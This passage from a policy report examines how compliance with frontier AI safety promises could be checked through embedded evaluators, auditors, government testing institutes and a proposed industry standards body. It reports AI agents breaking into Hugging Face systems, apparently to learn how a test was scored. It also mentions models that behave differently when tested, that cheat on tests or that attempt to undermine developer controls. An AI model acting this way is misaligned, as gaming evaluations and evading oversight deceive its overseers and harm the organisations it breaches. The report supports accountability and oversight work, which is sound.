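9. *Optional part.* A party may decline Schedule B, on sharing incident reports. It must accept everything else.

10. *Entry into force.* This agreement enters into force 30 days after the registrar has received signatures and board resolutions from four of the five developers. If the registrar has not received them by 30 June 2027, all signatures lapse.

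11. *New parties.* Any developer of a covered model may join on the same terms.

12. *Register.* The registrar will publish every signature, board approval, refusal of Schedule B and notice of withdrawal within two working days, and will keep old entries online.

13. *Merger or sale.* A party will not complete a merger, or sell the business that trains its covered models, until the new owner has signed this agreement.

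14. *Amendment.* An amendment binds only the parties that sign it, under the same rules as the original text.

15. *Withdrawal.* A party may withdraw by giving the registrar six months' notice with reasons. Clause 6 continues to apply to any model whose testing began before the notice expired. If fewer than four parties remain, any of them may leave on 30 days' notice.

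## Making compliance checkable

Each kind of safety promise leaves its own evidence, and the company usually holds most of it. The table lists the evidence for five common promises, who could inspect it with the company's permission, and what outsiders can check without permission.

| Promise | Evidence it leaves | Who could inspect it | What outsiders can check now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release | Test reports, and dated copies of the model that the testers used | The testers or an auditor | Whether a report exists, but not whether the company released the model it describes |
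| Report incidents | Security logs, monitoring alerts, staff messages | An embedded evaluator, or the victim of an attack | Only incidents that someone outside notices |
| Protect model weights | Access records, staff permissions, results of mock break-ins | A security auditor bound to secrecy | Almost nothing |
| Limit training | Logs of computing jobs, and copies of the model saved during training | An embedded evaluator, or a firm that rents out the computers | Almost nothing |
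| Pause | The same training logs, and records of what staff are working on | An embedded evaluator | Whether releases stop, but not whether training does |

Without special access, outsiders can't check whether a company has kept a promise to protect model weights, limit training or stop training. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Altman told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that OpenAI would slow down. If OpenAI then released nothing for three months, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had slowed its training or was training a larger model at full speed.

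A promise to report incidents is only a little easier to check, because a company that hides an incident looks the same as one that had none. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) records that the Australian government called the disclosure inadequate after an OpenAI agent got into a government health website. The government could complain because it had found out about the break-in, but if a victim never notices one, the only evidence may be in the developer's own logs.

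### Embedded evaluators

Until recently, outside testers often received a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why that is too late. A model can do serious harm while the company uses it internally. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

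Suppose an evaluator has to check whether the fictional developer Larch has stopped training its next flagship model. The evaluator needs the computing logs, which show what is running. It also needs to question engineers, who may know that a job labelled "maintenance" is really training. Copies of the model saved on different dates would show whether its abilities were still improving. Finally, the evaluator needs the right to publish its findings so that people outside Larch can learn the answer.

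Anthropic began giving METR this kind of access in October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some evidence about its safety work is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so it wants evaluators to see it and publish reasoned conclusions. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

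The table compares three of these arrangements. The terms come from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people, after Amodei promised permanent access | Six people for four months | A team for six weeks from early December |
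| What it can see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | Relevant code, data, training results and saved copies of agreed models | A handful of models, selected safety tests and many transcripts |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Material it considers infeasible or unsafe to share, or intellectual property | Anything beyond the agreed access |
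| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | OpenAI can limit the evidence that Apollo publishes | OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |

Anthropic has given METR far broader access than the OpenAI pilots give Apollo or Transluce. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on the same risks. But METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

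METR also has two assessments planned at OpenAI, the first of which covers the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can choose its own priorities within the access it has agreed with OpenAI. Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this resembles contract work.

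OpenAI's rules on how assessors can talk to its staff drew the most criticism. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

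Apollo also can't easily publish what approved employees tell it. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, Apollo can report it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that information was missing, but they might not know that it was about the monitor.

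The ban on publishing Transluce's results for internal-only models is at least as serious. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out that the best-known incidents of 2026 happened during testing, before the systems reached customers. Transluce's full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside management will see them, but the public won't.

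Whether OpenAI has kept its word depends on which promise is meant. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented the scheme as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord, which calls only for an independent auditor or evaluator. Altman had earlier promised to match Anthropic's employee-like access. Mowshowitz concludes that the pilots don't meet that promise, which seems right for now, since Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. But Altman's promise had no reported deadline, so OpenAI can describe itself as merely late, and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027.

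Formal access for outside evaluators is also less useful if employees are afraid to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders can't tell who is right, but Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. A written rule on what staff may tell an evaluator would protect both the employees and the company's legitimate secrets.

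### What investigators learned about the Hugging Face breach

METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, investigated the July breach and published their findings on 26 August 2026. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents had joined the attack. It also concluded that these agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers.

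Hugging Face could not have established these facts from its own records. It could see that somebody had broken into its systems, and it announced this on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible. Counting the agents and judging their motives required their messages to one another and records of their reasoning, which OpenAI held. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR's proposed method for such investigations also includes interviewing staff and studying the training that might have encouraged the behaviour.

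Knowing why the agents broke in is particularly useful for preventing another break-in. A developer might respond to agents looking for the answers by hiding them better, but if the agents were trying to understand the scoring, it may need to change what it rewards during training. An outsider who knew only that there had been a break-in would have had little basis for choosing between these responses.

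An investigation of one incident reveals little about others, such as the more than 80 losses of control alleged in California's lawsuit. To check a promise to report every incident, an evaluator would have to search the company's logs for unreported incidents. METR can begin such a search in its OpenAI assessment, which looks for misbehaviour that the company's own monitors missed, but only within one training run.

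### External auditors

An external audit first needs a standard that the company could fail. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, covers how an organisation assigns responsibility and handles risk, but it doesn't set the point at which a frontier model becomes too dangerous to release. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard for the conditions under which evaluators work, which Transluce will use to document its time at OpenAI. AEF-1 can show whether an evaluator had enough freedom, but not whether the developer's safeguards were good enough.

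One alternative is to audit the developer's own claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims and then report publicly. One claim in Apollo's OpenAI pilot is that models have not tried to undermine their developers' controls during internal use, which a single clear attempt would disprove. By comparison, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defined outside assessments as evaluations that "confirm or provide additional evidence to" a developer's claims. OpenAI also wanted these assessments to reveal blind spots, but an auditor hired to confirm a claim may look less hard for evidence against it.

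Finding no attempts is weaker evidence, and its strength depends on who chose the records. Suppose Larch's model attempts subversion in one of every 1,000 internal sessions. An auditor who reads 3,000 sessions picked at random, and can recognise an attempt, has only about a 5 per cent chance of finding none. If Larch picks the 3,000 sessions, finding none may prove nothing, because Larch could leave out the sessions with attempts. An auditor therefore needs the right to choose the sessions as well as to read them.

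The second requirement is that auditors be independent of the companies they check. The collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001 exposed this problem in financial auditing. In 2000, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and another $27 million for other services, so a harsh audit could have cost Andersen more than the audit fee. Congress responded by restricting the other services that auditors may sell to the listed companies they audit. It also required a committee of directors, instead of management, to hire the auditor.

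Anthropic's choice of Accenture raises a similar concern. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet. Anthropic itself lists independence among the things evaluators need and says they should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, but a large commercial partnership can create much the same conflict.

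The evaluator Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace, so donors have to pay its staff. Donors may manage that for a six-week pilot but struggle to fund evaluations of every large developer. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model. A common fund could provide one. If five developers each paid $20 million a year into a fund that assigned the auditors, an auditor could criticise one of them without losing that developer's fee.

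The last question is who sees the auditor's report. Under the White House Accord it goes to a committee of the board, which can order changes but may have reasons to keep bad news private. The Cato Institute suggests that audits could help courts distinguish recklessness from an honest accident. That benefits the public, but it gives the company a reason to keep the audit narrow, because a report listing unrepaired faults would help anyone who later sued. A reasonable compromise is to give the board the full report and publish a shorter version that lists the claims tested, the result for each and whatever the auditor could not check.

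### Testing by government institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, are government bodies that test frontier models. Both rely on companies' cooperation. They can ask for a model, test it, advise the developer and warn their governments about what they find. Neither has a general legal power to demand an unreleased model, insist on a minimum testing period, block a release or fine a company that refuses.

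Cooperation can still give the two institutes useful access. In a survey response to the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that it had worked with both and with several private assessors, and that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates. An early version gives testers more time and shows them how the model is changing. But OpenAI decided when to provide it, and the institutes could do nothing if a company chose to send a model two days before launch.

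Unlike private testers, government testers don't depend on a developer's fees, and they can use classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that a company's own testers may lack. But people in the industry doubt that CAISI has enough expertise and money to examine increasingly complex models, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

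The US government has more power to restrict access to models than CAISI has to test them. In June 2026, a government directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models after a report that someone could bypass a safeguard. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update. A government that restricts access to a model without a right to inspect it acts on weaker evidence.

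In November 2026 the Australian government announced plans to require frontier developers operating in the country to allow independent evaluation and report incidents rapidly, with significant penalties for refusing. The law firm Piper Alderman cautions that the announcement includes no draft law, starting date or definition of which models it would cover. If the plan becomes law, how much inspectors could check would depend on how long they had and what they could see.

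### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), that could set common standards for this work. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that they hoped to launch SAFA without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027. In December, the White House's task force was using the Frontier Model Forum to communicate with the accord's signatories, which suggests that SAFA was not yet ready for that role.

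李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the fullest published summary of the plan, lists four functions for SAFA. It would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, define what the laboratories' existing voluntary commitments require in practice, and accredit independent auditors. Defining the commitments would be especially useful. If SAFA defined "adequate testing" as a list of named tests, outsiders could check whether a laboratory had kept a promise that is now too vague to verify. The planners had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself, which might duplicate CAISI's work.

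Membership was also undecided. 李 reports that the planners did not expect Meta or many developers of open models to be among the first companies assessed, though the standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had already rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them.

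The planners have not announced who will pay for SAFA. The idea came from a July proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who expected funding to be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry". SAFA is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokers in the United States with funding from its members. But FINRA has legal powers that SAFA would lack.

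| | FINRA | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The Securities Exchange Act of 1934, as Congress amended it in 1938 | An agreement among private companies |
| Who must join | Nearly every brokerage firm that deals with the public | Nobody, so far |
| Who oversees it | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which approves most of its rules | No government body |
| Access to evidence | Members must supply documents and testimony | Not announced |
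| Discipline | Fines, suspension and expulsion, which the SEC can review | Not announced |

Expulsion from FINRA is a serious threat because a firm outside it can hardly do business with the public, but a developer expelled from SAFA could keep selling its models. SAFA could write fines into its membership contract, and a court might enforce them, but a company that expected a large fine could decline to join or leave before the breach. Expulsion would hurt more if insurers, government buyers or cloud providers dealt only with members, though that would also strengthen Gomez's complaint.

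Even FINRA's power over its members depends on government review. In 2024, after Alpine Securities sued, a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the firm before the SEC could review the decision.

The three companies originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, as Stan reports. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) argues for independent standard-setting and auditing rather than a regulator that the White House controls. SAFA would be independent of the White House, but as planned it would not be independent of the companies whose models it assessed.

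SAFA's choice of leaders could create a further conflict of interest. The candidates for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. SAFA accredits auditors, so if Barnes advised it while still running METR, she would be helping to set the rules for her own organisation. Few people know the subject this well, so SAFA will probably need strict rules on when its advisers must step aside.

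SAFA also raises a question of competition law. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the three companies don't need an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Two senators have nevertheless proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about threats such as loss of control. Lehane's claim would be harder to defend if SAFA began telling members when they could release a model.

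### When a promise pays to keep

Inspection deters a company only if being caught costs enough. In the simplest case, a company that cares only about money does at least as well by keeping a promise when

*chance of detection × loss on detection ≥ gain from breaking it*.

The figures here are invented. Suppose Larch would gain $100 million by skipping a promised test. If the only consequence is a $1 million penalty, Larch still gains $99 million even when an inspector is certain to catch it. If detection would instead cost Larch $500 million in penalties, lost customers and higher borrowing costs, a 20 per cent chance of detection is just enough to cancel the expected gain, because 20 per cent of $500 million is $100 million.

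Embedding an evaluator mainly raises the chance of detection. If outsiders would catch Larch 5 per cent of the time and an evaluator raises that to 20 per cent, the expected loss rises from $25 million to $100 million. With the $1 million penalty, the same evaluator would raise the expected loss by only $150,000. SB 53's maximum penalty is also $1 million per violation, so when a company stands to gain a lot from a breach, most of the deterrence has to come from other losses. Many of those depend on publicity, because customers can't leave over a breach that only a board committee knows about.

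Detection before release deters Larch more than detection afterwards because Larch also loses the gain. Suppose an evaluator can catch the skipped test in time for Larch's board to stop the launch. Larch then keeps the $100 million gain only if nobody catches it. If detection also causes a separate $100 million loss, a 50 per cent chance of early detection is enough to deter Larch, whereas detection after release would have to be certain.

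Auditors can also wrongly accuse companies that comply. If this happens 5 per cent of the time, a company risks the loss even when it keeps its promise, so deterrence depends on how much a breach adds to that risk. With a 20 per cent chance of catching a real breach and a $500 million loss, a breach adds only $75 million to the expected loss, which is less than Larch's gain. The auditor would have to catch 25 per cent of breaches for the added loss to match that gain. A fair procedure for disputing findings therefore strengthens deterrence as well as protecting the company.

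The loss may also come too late to matter much. If Larch's managers value a dollar in three years at 70 cents today, a $500 million loss three years away counts as $350 million, and the chance of detection has to rise to about 29 per cent. Managers who expect to have left by then may ignore the loss.

A company could gain much more by breaking a promise to pause. If breaking a pause would be worth $10 billion to Larch, a 20 per cent chance of detection would deter it only if being caught meant losing at least $50 billion. Few penalties come close to that, so a serious pause would need a much higher chance of detection, or someone with the power to stop the training when it starts.

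Companies can't measure these quantities precisely, and many executives keep promises for reasons other than money. The calculation is most useful for finding which part of a scheme is too weak. The remedy depends on whether a developer admits excellent inspectors but loses nothing if they find a violation, or faces heavy fines but admits no inspectors.

### Trade secrets, security and dependence

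Companies object that inspectors will reveal trade secrets. This is a real concern, because the same information can be both commercially valuable and relevant to safety. For example, Larch's method of rewarding its model during training might be both its main advantage over its rival Alder and the reason the model cheats on tests. Before Anthropic settled its terms with METR, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

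An evaluator can usually examine secret evidence and publish only its conclusion. Readers then have to trust the evaluator's judgment, so they need to know where the company removed evidence. METR can publicly disagree with a redaction by Anthropic without revealing what was removed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right, to explain the limits of Apollo's work, as essential. This approach answers the objection to publication fairly well, but it helps less when a company uses trade secrecy to keep evidence from the evaluator altogether, because nobody independent can then judge whether that evidence mattered.

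The security objection is that every additional person with access could steal something or let in someone who does. This objection is strongest against copying a model to an outside organisation's computers. Six evaluators using company laptops in a company office add much less risk, especially if the developer already trusts far more of its own staff with the same systems. OpenAI reviews Transluce's staff before admitting them and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable, but a developer could use it to exclude a difficult inspector. Publishing the number of refusals and the general reason for each would make that harder.

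The hardest objection to answer is that evaluators depend on the companies they assess, because refusing payment removes only one form of dependence. Transluce takes no fee, but it hopes for broader access in 2027, and OpenAI will decide whether to grant it. An evaluator that wants further access has a reason to be gentle in its first report. The relationship can also become closer. According to a report by The Information, relayed by Mowshowitz, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI's rules for assessors cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which normally limit moves between an inspector and the company it inspects.

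Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the practice of placing permanent inspectors in the largest banks. But a bank can't send its inspectors away after an unwelcome report, because the law gives them the right to be there. A developer could give its evaluator some of the same protection through a contract that sets a three-year term, allows the developer to end it early only for a serious security breach, and lets an outside body choose the replacement.
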